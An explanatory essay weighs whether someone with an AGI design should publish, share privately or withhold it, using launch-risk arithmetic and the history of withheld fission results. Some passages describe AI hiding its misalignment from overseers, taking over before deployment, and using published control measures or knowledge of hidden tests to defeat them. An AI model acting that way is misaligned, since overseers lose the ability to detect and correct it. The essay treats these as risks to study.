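# Whether to publish or withhold a way to build AGI, and how sure of its alignment a builder should be

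## The decision and the terms needed to discuss it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Companies and some people working alone are trying to build one. Anyone who believes they know how must decide whom to tell, whether to build it, and how sure to be that it is safe before using it. Such a system might cure diseases and speed up science, but if it pursued the wrong goals, it might do irreversible harm.

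The forum post *Memetic hazards of AGI architecture posts* asks whether it is dangerous to describe a workable AGI design, and what someone who has one should do. Its author had been writing up a design that combined existing AI techniques and seemed buildable within three to five years, or sooner with serious effort, but granted that it might well not work. The author leaned towards discussing the design covertly with people who work on AI safety, who could judge whether it was feasible and start working out how to control it. The author thought this would be much easier than working out how to control a system whose shape nobody knows yet.

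What worried the author is more commonly called an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. The word "true" matters because a description of a design that fails gives nobody the means to build AGI. The person with the idea usually can't tell whether their design would work.

Futurism's *Should Evil AI Research Be Published?* reports a starker version. An audience member at a conference in Prague asked a panel whether a scientist who has worked out how to build an evil AGI should publish the method, patent it or keep it secret. When one panellist recommended publishing, the questioner added that no good could come of the system. That condition removes most of the difficulty, because people facing the real decision don't know whether their system would turn out well and may not know whether it would run at all.

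### Three people who can face the choice

*Shall we bite the apple?* describes "hypothetically" a small program that would rewrite and improve itself until it became an AGI. Its author, working alone, was a programmer with 34 years' experience who had left a mathematics degree unfinished. In the hypothetical, each component had passed its own test, and the remaining steps were to rewrite the parts in a faster language, join them and start the program. The author saw several options: do nothing and watch someone else get there, publish the method without the program, find a funder who would pay for a secure test site and then partly control the result, or build it alone and see what happened. The author admitted having no way to guarantee that anyone could stop the process once it began. Neither this post nor the earlier one contains evidence that the design would have worked.

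A laboratory employee with an unpublished method may only have to tell a few colleagues for building to start, because they already have the machines. A theorist with the same idea has to persuade strangers, who then have to find money. The closest public illustration of the employee's position comes from someone more senior, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he discussed with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel why people learn from so much less data than machines do. He said he had opinions about a principle that might close the gap, but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely". He blamed "circumstances" and did not say that the idea was dangerous, and ordinary commercial secrecy would explain his silence equally well.

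The head of a company with a trained but unreleased system knows it can be built and must decide whether and when to use it. Developers have already held back finished models, using thresholds discussed later. The company head can test the real system, which neither the theorist nor the employee can do, but investors and competitors press for a release. Sutskever called the market a "rat race" that forces difficult trade-offs, and he gave insulation from it as the main argument for developing superintelligence without selling products along the way.

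### Knowing how and being able to build

The theorist and the company head differ mostly in computing power. *Shall we bite the apple?* concedes that a laptop would not have the capacity to develop the program. A training run is the computation that turns data into a working model. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates of the most expensive run to date, a figure that has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, to hundreds of millions of dollars. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, only about 10% of it on the final runs behind released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and other research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing of all kinds for 2026.

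So a theorist with a correct design would still be a long way from an AGI, but the design might make one much cheaper for people who are able to build it. If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer can, as Epoch AI points out, repeat the result for a fraction of the original cost. On OpenAI's 2024 figures, the saving could approach nine-tenths at the very most, though those figures cover one company in one year, and much of the exploration would have concerned other questions.

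Sutskever thinks someone can get fairly far towards proving an idea without a data centre. He recalled that AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, used two graphics processors (GPUs). He added that no experiment in the 2017 paper introducing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64. Patel objected that the transformer became the standard only after people had validated it at larger and larger scales. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* partly supports Patel's objection, saying that testing whether a method still works at scale often takes a lot of computing. Someone with a modest budget can probably get a suggestive result, but is much less likely to establish whether the idea would lead to an AGI.

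Steven Byrnes, a researcher on AGI safety, rejects the premise that AGI needs a data centre. In *Foom & Doom 1* he guesses that a future kind of AI, closer to the human brain than to a language model, could reach human level on roughly one consumer gaming GPU, which would also be enough to train it from scratch. If he is right, tens of thousands of actors could probably train a superintelligence once the method was known. He bases this on his views about what computations the brain performs, and nobody has built such a system. The amount spent on language models doesn't refute his guess, since he is talking about a different method. Publishing a design that needs a billion dollars of hardware would help a handful of organisations, while publishing one that needs only a gaming computer would come close to handing out the system. The first forum author's design, which combined existing techniques,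 would more likely cost about as much as existing systems.

### The options, from easiest to hardest to reverse

1. **Drop the idea.** The person stops work and can take it up again at any time.
2. **Keep it private.** They go on thinking and writing but tell nobody. They can change their mind later, unless someone steals the notes or finds the same thing independently.
3. **Tell a few people.** Nobody can make a listener forget, and every listener can tell others. What survives is some influence over who hears next.
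4. **Publish.** That influence is gone. Readers will include people with large computers and little caution.
5. **Build a small version.** The builder learns whether the idea has anything in it, and so does anyone who sees the result.
6. **Build in full.** The owner can still delete the system, but there is now something to steal, and people who paid for it and want to use it.
7. **Launch.** The system goes to work at a scale where a failure could not be undone.

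The order is rough in the middle. A programmer can erase a prototype that never left one machine, but nobody can recall a published paper. The prototype still comes later in the list because, once word of it gets out, a working demonstration removes doubts that a description would leave. Sutskever made a similar point to Patel when he said that reading an essay about what AI will do is "incomparable" to seeing an AI do it.

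The gap between fully building AGI and launching it matters most for the company head. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), a working paper on when to accept the risks of such a system, divides the wait into the time until AGI is technically ready to deploy and any deliberate pause after that. Bostrom considers the pause valuable because researchers would have the real system to study. They could run it under constraints, probe how it fails, and perhaps use it to speed up their safety work.

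Real launches will seldom happen all at once. Bostrom acknowledges that deployment may be a continuous process but treats it as one event for simplicity, and Sutskever expects any plan to include gradual release. "Launch" is best understood as the step in that process after which nobody could undo a failure.

Building and launching are separate steps only to the extent that the builder can contain the system, so some builders may get no pause between them. For the programmer who could not promise to stop the program once it started, building it would also mean launching it. Byrnes thinks that an AI of the kind he describes could take over before anyone deployed it, even inside the organisation that made it. If he is right, a company that builds the full system has already accepted much of the risk of launching, whatever it decides afterwards.

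### Terms and a small calculation

People disagree about where AGI begins. Byrnes's test is whether a system could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help, and by that test he judged that AGI did not yet exist. Sutskever told Patel that the term arose as a reaction to "narrow" AI, such as chess programs, and that taken strictly it would exclude humans, who lack most knowledge and learn on the job. *Superintelligence* is an AI system that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work. Bostrom declines to define either term precisely because he says his argument does not depend on where the line falls. Most of the decisions here don't depend on it either, but on whether the system is capable enough for a failure to be irreversible.

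*Alignment* is the property of an AI system that it pursues what its builders, or people generally, want it to pursue. Three quantities describe the choice of when to launch:

- **Launch risk (r)** is the probability that launching the system causes an irreversible catastrophe. Confidence in alignment is then 1 − r.
- **Rate of safety progress (λ)** is the proportion by which further work reduces the launch risk each year.
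- **Background hazard (h)** is the yearly probability of a catastrophe from other causes while the launch is delayed.

Suppose that the launch risk is 20% today and falls each year by 10% of its current value. After t years the risk is 20% × 0.9ᵗ, which is 18% after one year, 11.8% after five and 7% after ten. Confidence therefore rises from 80% to 93% over the decade. Each year of waiting removes less risk than the one before, from two percentage points in the first year to less than one in the tenth. Keeping λ, the rate of decline, constant is a simplification. Nobody has been in this situation, but Bostrom reasonably guesses that progress would be moderate before AGI exists, very fast for some weeks or months once researchers have the system, and eventually slow.

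The background hazard depends heavily on which losses one counts. Bostrom asks what is best for people now alive, for whom an ordinary death is also a catastrophe. He notes that 170,000 people die every day, and his assumption that the average person has 40 years left to live implies a hazard of about 2.5% a year. Someone who counts only the end of civilisation might put h at 0.1%. In the example above, a person who launches at once has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe. If they wait a year, the chance is 81.9% with the low hazard and just under 80% with the high one. Waiting is therefore clearly worthwhile for someone who counts only the end of civilisation but gains nothing for someone who also counts ordinary deaths, even if they agree entirely about the AI.

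The statement "I am 90% confident that it is aligned" has a similar problem, because it leaves open whom the system is aligned with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a builder means the system will do what the builder asks, and that half of the remaining 10% consists of failures people could notice and repair. The chance of an irreversible catastrophe through disobedience is then 5%. Now suppose that, if the system does obey, there is a one-in-ten chance that whoever controls it uses it to seize power permanently. That adds 9%, which brings the launch risk to 14%. *Shall we bite the apple?* raises this second danger as a concern about a funder's control.

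The definition of failure also needs to be stated. In Bostrom's model, failure means that everyone dies at once. Someone who also counts a disaster that kills a billion people, or a permanent dictatorship, will get a higher r for the same system. Two people can therefore both say "90%" and disagree about whether to launch, or give different figures while expecting the same things to happen.

Once builders have settled what the confidence figure refers to, they still need to decide how high it must be. An absolute threshold is a required confidence in alignment that does not depend on what other developers do. A relative threshold depends on how likely others are to build first and how safe their systems would be.

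## Publishing, telling a few people, or staying silent

Anyone with an unpublished design for AGI can roughly estimate how much danger publishing it would add. They have to guess how likely the design is to work, how likely it is that someone with the means to build it would take it up, and how long it would be before somebody else found it anyway.

Suppose that the design has a 5% chance of working and that publication would bring the launch forward by two years. On the later date the launch risk would have been 20%, after falling at a rate of 10% a year. The earlier launch loses the last two years of safety research, so its risk is 20% × e^(0.1 × 2), or 24.4%. (This treats the fall as continuous; the yearly steps used earlier would give 24.7%.) If the design works, publication adds about 4.4 percentage points of risk. With a 5% chance of working, that is 0.22 points in expectation, assuming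 that someone takes the design up. In symbols:

added risk = p × u × r × (e^(λΔ) − 1)

Here p is the chance that the design works, u the chance that a capable builder adopts it, r the launch risk on the later date, λ the rate of safety progress, and Δ the number of years publication brings the launch forward.

With eight billion people alive, a fifth of a percentage point in the chance of everyone dying amounts to 16 million expected deaths.

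### Guessing the inputs

Most people who think they know how to build AGI are wrong, and one reply to *Memetic hazards of AGI architecture posts* said its author was probably one of them. Another commenter argued that someone who can't build the system themselves isn't at the top of the field, so their design is unlikely to be correct and they can safely publish it. The response was that someone convinced of this has no reason to publish either. The arithmetic supports that response, since lowering p, the probability that the design is correct, from 5% to 0.1% makes both the expected harm and the expected good of publishing fifty times smaller. A low p therefore makes the decision matter less but doesn't favor either choice.

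The chance of uptake depends on who reads the design, so a laboratory employee's design is more likely to be taken up than an unknown theorist's. One commenter guessed that at least 95% of the people who hit on the same idea would do nothing with it, but added that it takes only one who acts effectively. An argument without a working demonstration might also interest alignment researchers but not the companies that could build the design, in which case u is lower for the harm than for the benefit.

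The same commenter warned that "secrets have short shelf lives" and that the author might get little notice before somebody else acted. If a design combines existing techniques, anyone who knows those techniques could find it. If others would have found it within three months, publication adds half a point of risk instead of 4.4. Somebody may even have it already. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, guesses in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that the public typically hears of a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists. Early publication also may not bring the launch forward at all if builders would still have to wait for something else, such as larger computers.

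Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, think researchers should ignore the argument that another group will soon publish the same result and ask what they would want the whole field to do. If ten researchers each hold one piece of a design, and each publishes because someone else soon would, together they may bring AGI forward by years, even though each expects to speed it up by only a few weeks. Shevlane and Dafoe do consider the chance that people who would misuse a result will discover it on their own.

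### What publication could gain

One of the forum commenters had private views about what current AI lacks and which research would supply it. The commenter reasoned that sharing them would slightly speed up AGI if they were right and probably do nothing if they were wrong, "so it's all downside". Nuclear physicists withheld results for similar reasons, and much later so did the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation.

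If the idea is correct, publishing it has a benefit that this argument leaves out: safety researchers can spend the remaining years on the kind of system that somebody is going to build. The commenter did promise to reconsider if some safety work turned out to depend on these thoughts.

The benefit has to be fairly large. Suppose that the launch would come in five years without publication and in three years with it. For the launch risk to fall to 20% in five years at 10% a year, it must be 33% today. The result then depends on how fast safety research proceeds once people can study the design:

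| Yearly rate of safety progress after publication | Launch risk in three years | Change if the design works | Change in expectation (p = 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no improvement) | 24.4% | +4.4 points | +0.22 points |
| 15% | 21.0% | +1.0 points | +0.05 points |
| 16.7% | 20.0% | none | none |
| 20% | 18.1% | −1.9 points | −0.10 points |

So with five years to go, publishing becomes the better choice if it raises the rate of safety progress by more than two-thirds. With ten years to go, a rise from 10% to 12.5% would be enough, while with three years to go the rate would have to triple.

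Such a rise is more plausible if little of the present safety work would carry over to the new design. If the design is a variation on today's language models, researchers are already studying something close to it and would gain little from seeing it. If it works quite differently, much of their current work may not apply to it, and knowing the design could well double their useful progress. But others would also take longer to find an unusual design on their own, so publishing it would bring the launch forward by more.

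An earlier launch also means fewer years of exposure to other dangers. If this background hazard is 0.1% a year, the earlier figure, two fewer years of exposure hardly change the 4.4 points. If it is 2.5%, which includes ordinary deaths, they reduce the 4.4 points to about half a point, and a modest improvement in safety research would be enough to justify publishing. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), expects openness to have only a modest effect on the speed of AI progress and worries more about its effect on competition between developers.

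### The existence of a method

So far, publishing has meant releasing the design itself. A person could instead reveal only that they have a design, release evidence about whether a system built on it would be safe, or release the system once it is built. Each of these disclosures helps different people.

Claiming to have a method without describing it reveals the least, but it can still do harm. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, distinguishes data hazards, such as a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon, from idea hazards, where a general idea is enough to guide a well-prepared developer. He adds that just demonstrating that something is possible can help imitators, and that drawing attention to a potent idea can increase the risk even when the idea is already public. How much an announcement reveals depends on who makes it. A laboratory learns almost nothing from a stranger's claim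 to know how to build AGI, since anyone can make that claim, but a company that shows a working system lets its rivals know that their search can succeed.

Conspicuous secrecy has a similar effect. Bostrom observes that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the idea is valuable. A theorist who claims to have a dangerous secret and then refuses to explain it attracts attention and gives safety researchers nothing to work on.

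Companies have a better reason to reveal what their systems can do, since governments and outside researchers can then prepare. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that sharing the capabilities and limits of existing systems significantly reduces risk, even if it attracts investment. Bostrom is more doubtful in his openness paper, because disclosing capabilities helps society oversee AI but may also intensify the race. If governments and companies have no plan for dangerous capabilities, announcing them may do little except encourage competitors.

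### The method itself

Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more. In computer security, publishing a flaw often helps defenders more, because the software company can usually write a patch within weeks and distribute it automatically, and attackers might well have found the flaw anyway. AI researchers borrowed this argument in 2019, when OpenAI initially held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a text generator, for fear of misuse. Critics replied that people needed access to such tools to build defences.

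Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that the argument carries over to AI, because misuse of AI often exploits social habits that are hard to change. Criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, for example, exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research does more to help misuse than to prevent it.

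They write about deliberate misuse, but much of the danger from an AGI design comes from careless builders. They suggest in an appendix that their framework also applies to carelessness, except that a key defence is then to fix the technology itself, which researchers can do before they publish. For an AGI design, the fix would be a version that reliably pursues what its builders want. Publishing the design therefore favours the defence only if that version is nearly as easy to build as the unsafe one.

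*AGI in a vulnerable world* (Bergal 2020), a post for the research group AI Impacts, describes a future in which a very large number of people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build a safe one. Bergal thinks this is more likely if safe AGI is considerably harder to build, if progress depends more on software than on computing power, if the computing power available to individuals grows quickly, and if organisations are bad at keeping software secret. Byrnes's guess that a gaming computer would be enough to train an AGI is an extreme case of this scenario. Bergal offers the scenario as an extrapolation and isn't sure how much weight it deserves. She suggests heavy investment in secrecy and information security as one response. But her last condition limits what secrecy can achieve, because the method would be hard to keep secret in the same world where publishing it would do the most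 harm.

Who gains from a disclosure depends on what the owner releases. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who can use a piece of knowledge but couldn't discover it. Code helps less skilled teams. Trained weights, the numbers that a training run produces, help people who couldn't afford the run. A scientific insight helps skilled teams that had nearly reached it. If only a handful of people could have had the insight, even the strongest laboratories are in the zone. If an AGI design is original but expensive, the few companies able to build it are in the zone too.

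Publishing the design would narrow the gap between those companies, which is Bostrom's main objection to openness about science and code. Suppose an AI needs six months of work on its controls after the rest of it is finished. A developer with a year's lead can stop to do that work, but one with a month's lead who stops may hand the lead to someone less careful. The earlier calculation leaves out this effect. If silence would have given the leader time for a pause that cut the risk from 20% to 15%, publication adds 9.4 percentage points to the risk instead of 4.4.

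Bostrom notes that publishing does less harm when advanced AI is still far off, because the information would probably have spread by then anyway. He was writing in 2017, when open-source approaches still seemed to be on the rise, according to the policy institute Chatham House. When laboratories share less, an unpublished idea takes longer to spread, so this justification for publishing early is weaker.

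### Evidence about safety

Bostrom writes that openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", provided it doesn't reveal too much else. One of his reasons is that builders get more objective feedback about an AI's abilities than about its safety, so they can more easily fool themselves about its safety. Outside critics may therefore help safety research more than they help research on making AI more capable.

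A theorist will struggle to meet Bostrom's proviso, because they can hardly explain what might make a design unsafe without describing the design. The head of a company can meet it more easily, by publishing test results and a *safety case* (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) while keeping the training method private.

Information meant for defence can also help attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe mention Grover, a system that generates fake news articles. A university team published it to help people guard against such systems. When the team filtered out the articles that its own detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect.

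The philosopher Jakob Stenseke takes this worry much further. His *Counter-productivity and suspicion* (2025) gives two arguments against discussing how to control an AGI. The first is that a misaligned AGI could use published control efforts to defeat them. The second is that open discussion may make an AGI more likely to see humanity as a threat and treat people accordingly. In a forum summary, *Don't talk about the AGI control problem*, he recalls that the idea seemed silly to him when it first occurred to him about ten years earlier. He now thinks the arguments also apply to alignment research, though less directly.

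His first argument is strongest against measures that work only while the AI doesn't know about them, such as a hidden test. A machine without a network connection stays disconnected even if the AI has read about it, and outside critics can look for flaws in such a measure only if they know of it. A builder could publish the general scheme and keep the particular tests secret. People have discussed the control of AI in public for decades, so one more paper adds little to an AI's grounds for suspicion. An AI clever enough to be dangerous could probably work out from its own circumstances that people want to control it. Stenseke rejects the objections he considers to the two arguments, but he leaves open whether anyone should adopt the policy of silence.

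### The finished system, and building it in secret

A developer can release a finished system by publishing its weights or by letting people use it over a network. The developer can monitor network access and cut it off, but nobody can recall weights once they are published.

Withholding weights doesn't always gain much time. Two master's students at Brown University replicated a version of GPT-2 and published it, partly to show how easily a malicious group could do the same. GPT-2 was small by today's standards, and far fewer people could repeat a training run that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

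Kokotajlo is more worried about a company that builds AGI and tells almost nobody. He expects leaders to keep it secret for some months by default, because they will fear a public backlash, fiercer competition and attempts to shut them down. Only a few dozen people would then check whether the latest systems were aligned, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their concerns to take seriously. Some alignment failures lead a system to prevent people from noticing them, and a single such failure could be catastrophic once systems are more capable than their overseers. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a misaligned system that the people in charge believe is aligned. Even if it were aligned, they would hold unprecedented power, and fear of being tried for their earlier recklessness might tempt them to keep it.

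He used to oppose openness because he expected it to intensify the race. He changed his mind partly because he came to think rivals will race about as hard as they can regardless. He also expects China's government to find out about an American project even if the American public doesn't, much as Soviet spies learned of the Manhattan Project while Congress did not.

Kokotajlo's proposal stops well short of publishing everything. Companies would report how their best internal systems perform, publish a safety case and invite comments on it, and let employees criticise it in public without prior approval. They would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally. The weights would stay secret, and companies wouldn't have to hand over their methods. He estimates that these measures would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into examining the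 safety cases and the models. Ten times as many people won't make ten times as much progress, but in the earlier example an increase of two-thirds was enough.

Kokotajlo concedes that hostile groups would learn some things sooner, and he isn't confident about the particular policies. Rivals with only scores and access could still see which lines of research were working, show the results to investors, and train their own models on the system's answers. Kokotajlo replies that the main foreign adversaries will get most of this by spying, which may be true of a government with an intelligence service but isn't true of a start-up. The dispute is mainly about how much this would speed rivals up, and companies have an obvious motive to exaggerate that. Bostrom points out that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and that outsiders have reason to be sceptical when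 insiders ask for secrecy.

Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, already considered the fear of concentrated power justified, but noted that people working on AI safety disagreed about how open research should be. Bostrom agrees that openness makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits of advanced AI, but he describes an exception. If computers are plentiful and AGI lacks only one idea, publishing everything else makes it easier for a small team to find that idea and win. He also notes that a company that reserves the right to stop being open at the critical moment has made no credible promise to share the benefits.

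These arguments give a theorist no reason to publish a design, but they do count against giving it to a single company and having no further involvement, since that company could then build the system in secret.

### Telling a few people

One forum commenter endorsed the author's plan to start with small private discussions. A few well-chosen readers could find a fatal flaw or begin work on alignment without making the launch happen sooner, unless one of them tells others.

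The earlier example can be used to estimate how many people a builder could tell before the risk of a leak outweighs the benefit. Suppose that a few private readers raise the rate of safety progress from 10% to 11% a year. Over five years, the launch risk falls to 19.0% instead of 20%. If the design leaks and brings the launch forward by two years, the risk is 23.7%. Telling these readers therefore lowers the expected risk as long as the chance of such a leak is below about 21%. If each reader independently has a 5% chance of leaking the design, the chance that at least one does is 18.5% with four readers and 22.6% with five. These numbers are invented, but the chance of a leak grows with every reader, and the fifth probably contributes less to safety than the first.

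A builder can test a small version of a design before deciding whether to share it. One forum commenter called scaled-down versions perfectly safe if the builder limits their computing power and keeps them away from important systems. Another objected that somebody might see the experiment and scale it up. The objection is sound, but if the design fails at the simplest task it was supposed to handle, the builder no longer has to decide whom to tell.

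The first person to tell should be someone who can find the mistake, who has no large computers of their own, and whose employer doesn't build AI. The next might be a researcher who works on the alignment of similar systems. Skill and good intentions aren't enough because, as a commenter told the forum author, people in AI safety mean different things by "aligned", and some will disagree about what the system should be for or how to get there. It helps to ask each candidate, before revealing anything about the design, whom they think an AGI should serve and what they would do if they found a way to build one. Choosing people from more than one organisation makes it harder for any of them to take over the idea. A laboratory employee has less choice, because their contract may require them to share inventions with the company.

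Deciding how much to tell at first is harder. The same commenter argued that advisers need full information or their advice will probably be wrong. That is true of advice about whether the design works, but advice about how to proceed requires much less. A person can say that they have a design that seems cheap to build, combines known techniques and hasn't been shared with anyone else, and then ask who should judge it. The full description can go to one technical reader. If that reader finds a fatal flaw, there may be nothing left to keep secret. If they don't, that is a reason to raise p, and the decision about whom to tell next matters more.

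The parties should settle several things before the description changes hands:

- whether the listener may tell anyone else, including an employer, and who has to agree first
- where they may keep notes, and whether they may put the design into a commercial AI system, which would send it to a company that could build it
- what each of them will do if the listener concludes that the design works
- what they will do if they disagree about publishing
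- when they will review the decision, and which events would bring the review forward

The disagreement clause needs the most thought, because any listener who remains free to publish alone can overrule all the others. When any one of several well-meaning people can act alone, the act happens too often, since the person who most overrates it decides. This is called the *unilateralist's curse*. A promise to wait for the others helps, but it rests on trust. A court might award damages for a broken confidentiality agreement, but it couldn't undo the leak.

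The risk of a leak is a good reason to tell one person at a time and to wait between disclosures. It doesn't justify waiting indefinitely, because other people may be working towards the same idea. Evidence that somebody else is close, such as a paper that contains most of the design, is the clearest sign that it's time to reconsider whom to tell. At that point, telling more safety researchers brings the launch forward by very little, and they have less time left to use what they learn.

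## What happened when scientists withheld dangerous results

How much time a person gains by keeping a dangerous idea secret depends on how soon others would find it on their own. Physicists, virologists and AI researchers have all withheld results because they feared how people might use them. Some of these results stayed secret for weeks and one for decades, though few were kept from everyone.

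### Neutrons from fission, 1933–39

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realised that if a neutron could break up an atom and release two more neutrons, the process might sustain itself and give off enormous energy. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Weart drew on interviews and the physicists' papers to reconstruct what happened next. Leading British physicists thought the reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms Szilard had in mind at the time. They also suspected that he wanted the patent for the money.

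The Soviet physicist Lev Landau had the same idea in 1934 and didn't publish it either, according to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022). Withholding the idea hardly mattered for five years, because nobody knew of a material in which the reaction would run. Then, in December 1938, Otto Hahn in Germany discovered that neutrons split uranium, and published almost at once. Only two people had thought of a chain reaction in the previous six years, but once Hahn's discovery was public, Enrico Fermi in New York, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer in California each saw the possibility within about a week of one another.

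Physicists did not yet know whether splitting uranium released enough neutrons to keep the reaction going. Fermi thought this unlikely and answered Szilard's first request for secrecy with "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi took this to mean playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. By the middle of March 1939, both had measured the neutrons at Columbia University and found about two for each atom split. Fermi still disliked secrecy but agreed to go along with the majority, and he asked the journal *Physical Review* to delay their papers.

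Szilard's group then tried to recruit other physicists. They would send papers to the journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what, but the journals would delay printing them, and laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Prominent British physicists, a rival group in Washington and the editor of *Physical Review* agreed. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr went along with the plan too, though he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

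Joliot-Curie's group had already published the first evidence of neutrons in March. Szilard had written to him in February, saying only that a cable might follow if the Americans decided on anything. No cable came for weeks, and the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. When a telegram arrived at the end of March, they replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because the American press had already reported similar work in Washington. Szilard answered that the Washington result was different and harmless. Joliot-Curie cabled back that he favored publishing.

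*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's 1945 account, attributes Joliot-Curie's refusal to a single published letter. Weart found more reasons. Joliot-Curie believed in open science and thought bombs were many years away. He expected privately circulated manuscripts to reach Germany anyway. His group might also lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power if someone else published first. And as far as the French knew, the only people behind the pact were two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group. Fermi had written to Joliot-Curie in February without mentioning secrecy.

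The Americans gave up withholding Columbia's papers after less than a month. In April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split atom, which was too high but convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, two groups of scientists independently wrote to the authorities, and a secret project followed within days. Weart concludes that the French paper set off official research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

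Silence may not have gained much. Any well-equipped laboratory could have repeated the measurement, and many physicists already knew why it mattered, so the delay might have been only months. Silence would also have slowed the British, whose later findings persuaded the American government to take the bomb seriously. If the aim was to stop Germany from getting a bomb first, delaying everyone equally would have achieved little.

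### Graphite and plutonium, 1940

The second attempt at secrecy was more successful. Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission when war broke out, but Americans carried on. In February 1940 Szilard withheld a paper in which he argued that a nuclear reactor would probably work. That spring Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how many neutrons graphite absorbs. A reactor needs a *moderator*, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more atoms, and the moderator must absorb very few neutrons itself. Graphite seemed to qualify, and it was far easier to get than the alternative, heavy water. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but he complied when George Pegram, a senior colleague, asked.

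In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured a sample of German graphite and concluded that carbon was unsuitable for a reactor. Germany turned to heavy water from Norway, and Allied attacks repeatedly disrupted the supply. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of the wartime reactor programmes, attributes the choice of heavy water to an error by Bothe. If that is right, he could have corrected it had he seen the American figure. Weart wrote in 1976 that publishing the figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

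Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) reject this story in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, after reworking the wartime measurements with modern data. A German theorist had calculated that a reactor could tolerate graphite with a neutron absorption of at most 7.8 millibarns, and Bothe reported 9.2 for his. They correct his figure to 7.7, which leaves almost no margin, and put the best American graphite of 1942 at 4.1. The German graphite contained much more boron, which absorbs neutrons.

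The Americans got their purer graphite by finding an unusually clean petroleum coke in Pennsylvania and taking over a manufacturer's production under the highest war priority. Germany had lost its imports of American petroleum coke in January 1940, and its steelmakers were short of coke of any kind. When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew that boron had contaminated the sample, but it judged that purer carbon was practically impossible to produce.

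If Park and colleagues are right, the Germans would have learned from the withheld figure that better graphite existed, but they would still have had to find some. The figure was also wrong, because Fermi's method made ordinary graphite look purer than it was. Ord adds that Soviet physicists published a correct account of graphite's qualities in *Physical Review* in 1940, and nobody who needed it seems to have noticed. But a figure published under Fermi's name would have reached Germany before Bothe's experiment, when there was still time to look for cleaner graphite. Withholding the figure was sensible because it had little downside, but the evidence that doing so misled the German programme is now weak. MIRI's *New report* (2015) presents a study of Szilard by the researcher Katja Grace, who judged that his secrecy probably slowed the Germans in expectation but may have made little difference.

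Another result came closer to showing how to build a bomb. In May 1940 Louis Turner at Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later called plutonium, that could itself be split. Szilard persuaded him to withhold it. A few weeks later two physicists at Berkeley, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, published the discovery of neptunium, the first step on the same route. They hadn't seen the connection with fission. Anyone who organises secrecy will face this problem, because people who don't know a result is dangerous have no reason to withhold it, and explaining the danger gives away part of the secret.

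Turner's idea stayed secret from some countries much longer than from others. German physicists worked out the plutonium route in July 1940, about two months after Turner, and the British did so early in 1941. The Soviets learned of it from spies in 1943, and only then found the neptunium paper, which had been in the library for three years.

The neptunium paper angered physicists as far away as Britain and helped settle the argument about secrecy. Gregory Breit, a physicist on a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, wrote to journal editors on his own initiative and asked them to send him papers on fission before printing them. His group cleared the harmless papers for publication and circulated the rest to a few researchers. He told authors he expected to publish their work eventually, with its original date and an acknowledgment of their public spirit. Within weeks, American journals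 were publishing hardly anything sensitive, without any government involvement. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but the war had changed his mind. German troops were then overrunning France.

Withholding results also revealed information. Soviet scientists noticed in 1940 that the names of prominent American physicists were disappearing from the journals and concluded that the United States was working on a bomb. The first printing of the Smyth report, in August 1945, included a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which by-products of fission absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. The Americans cut the sentence from the second printing. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and learned from the omission that the problem was important.

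### A physicist who changed his mind

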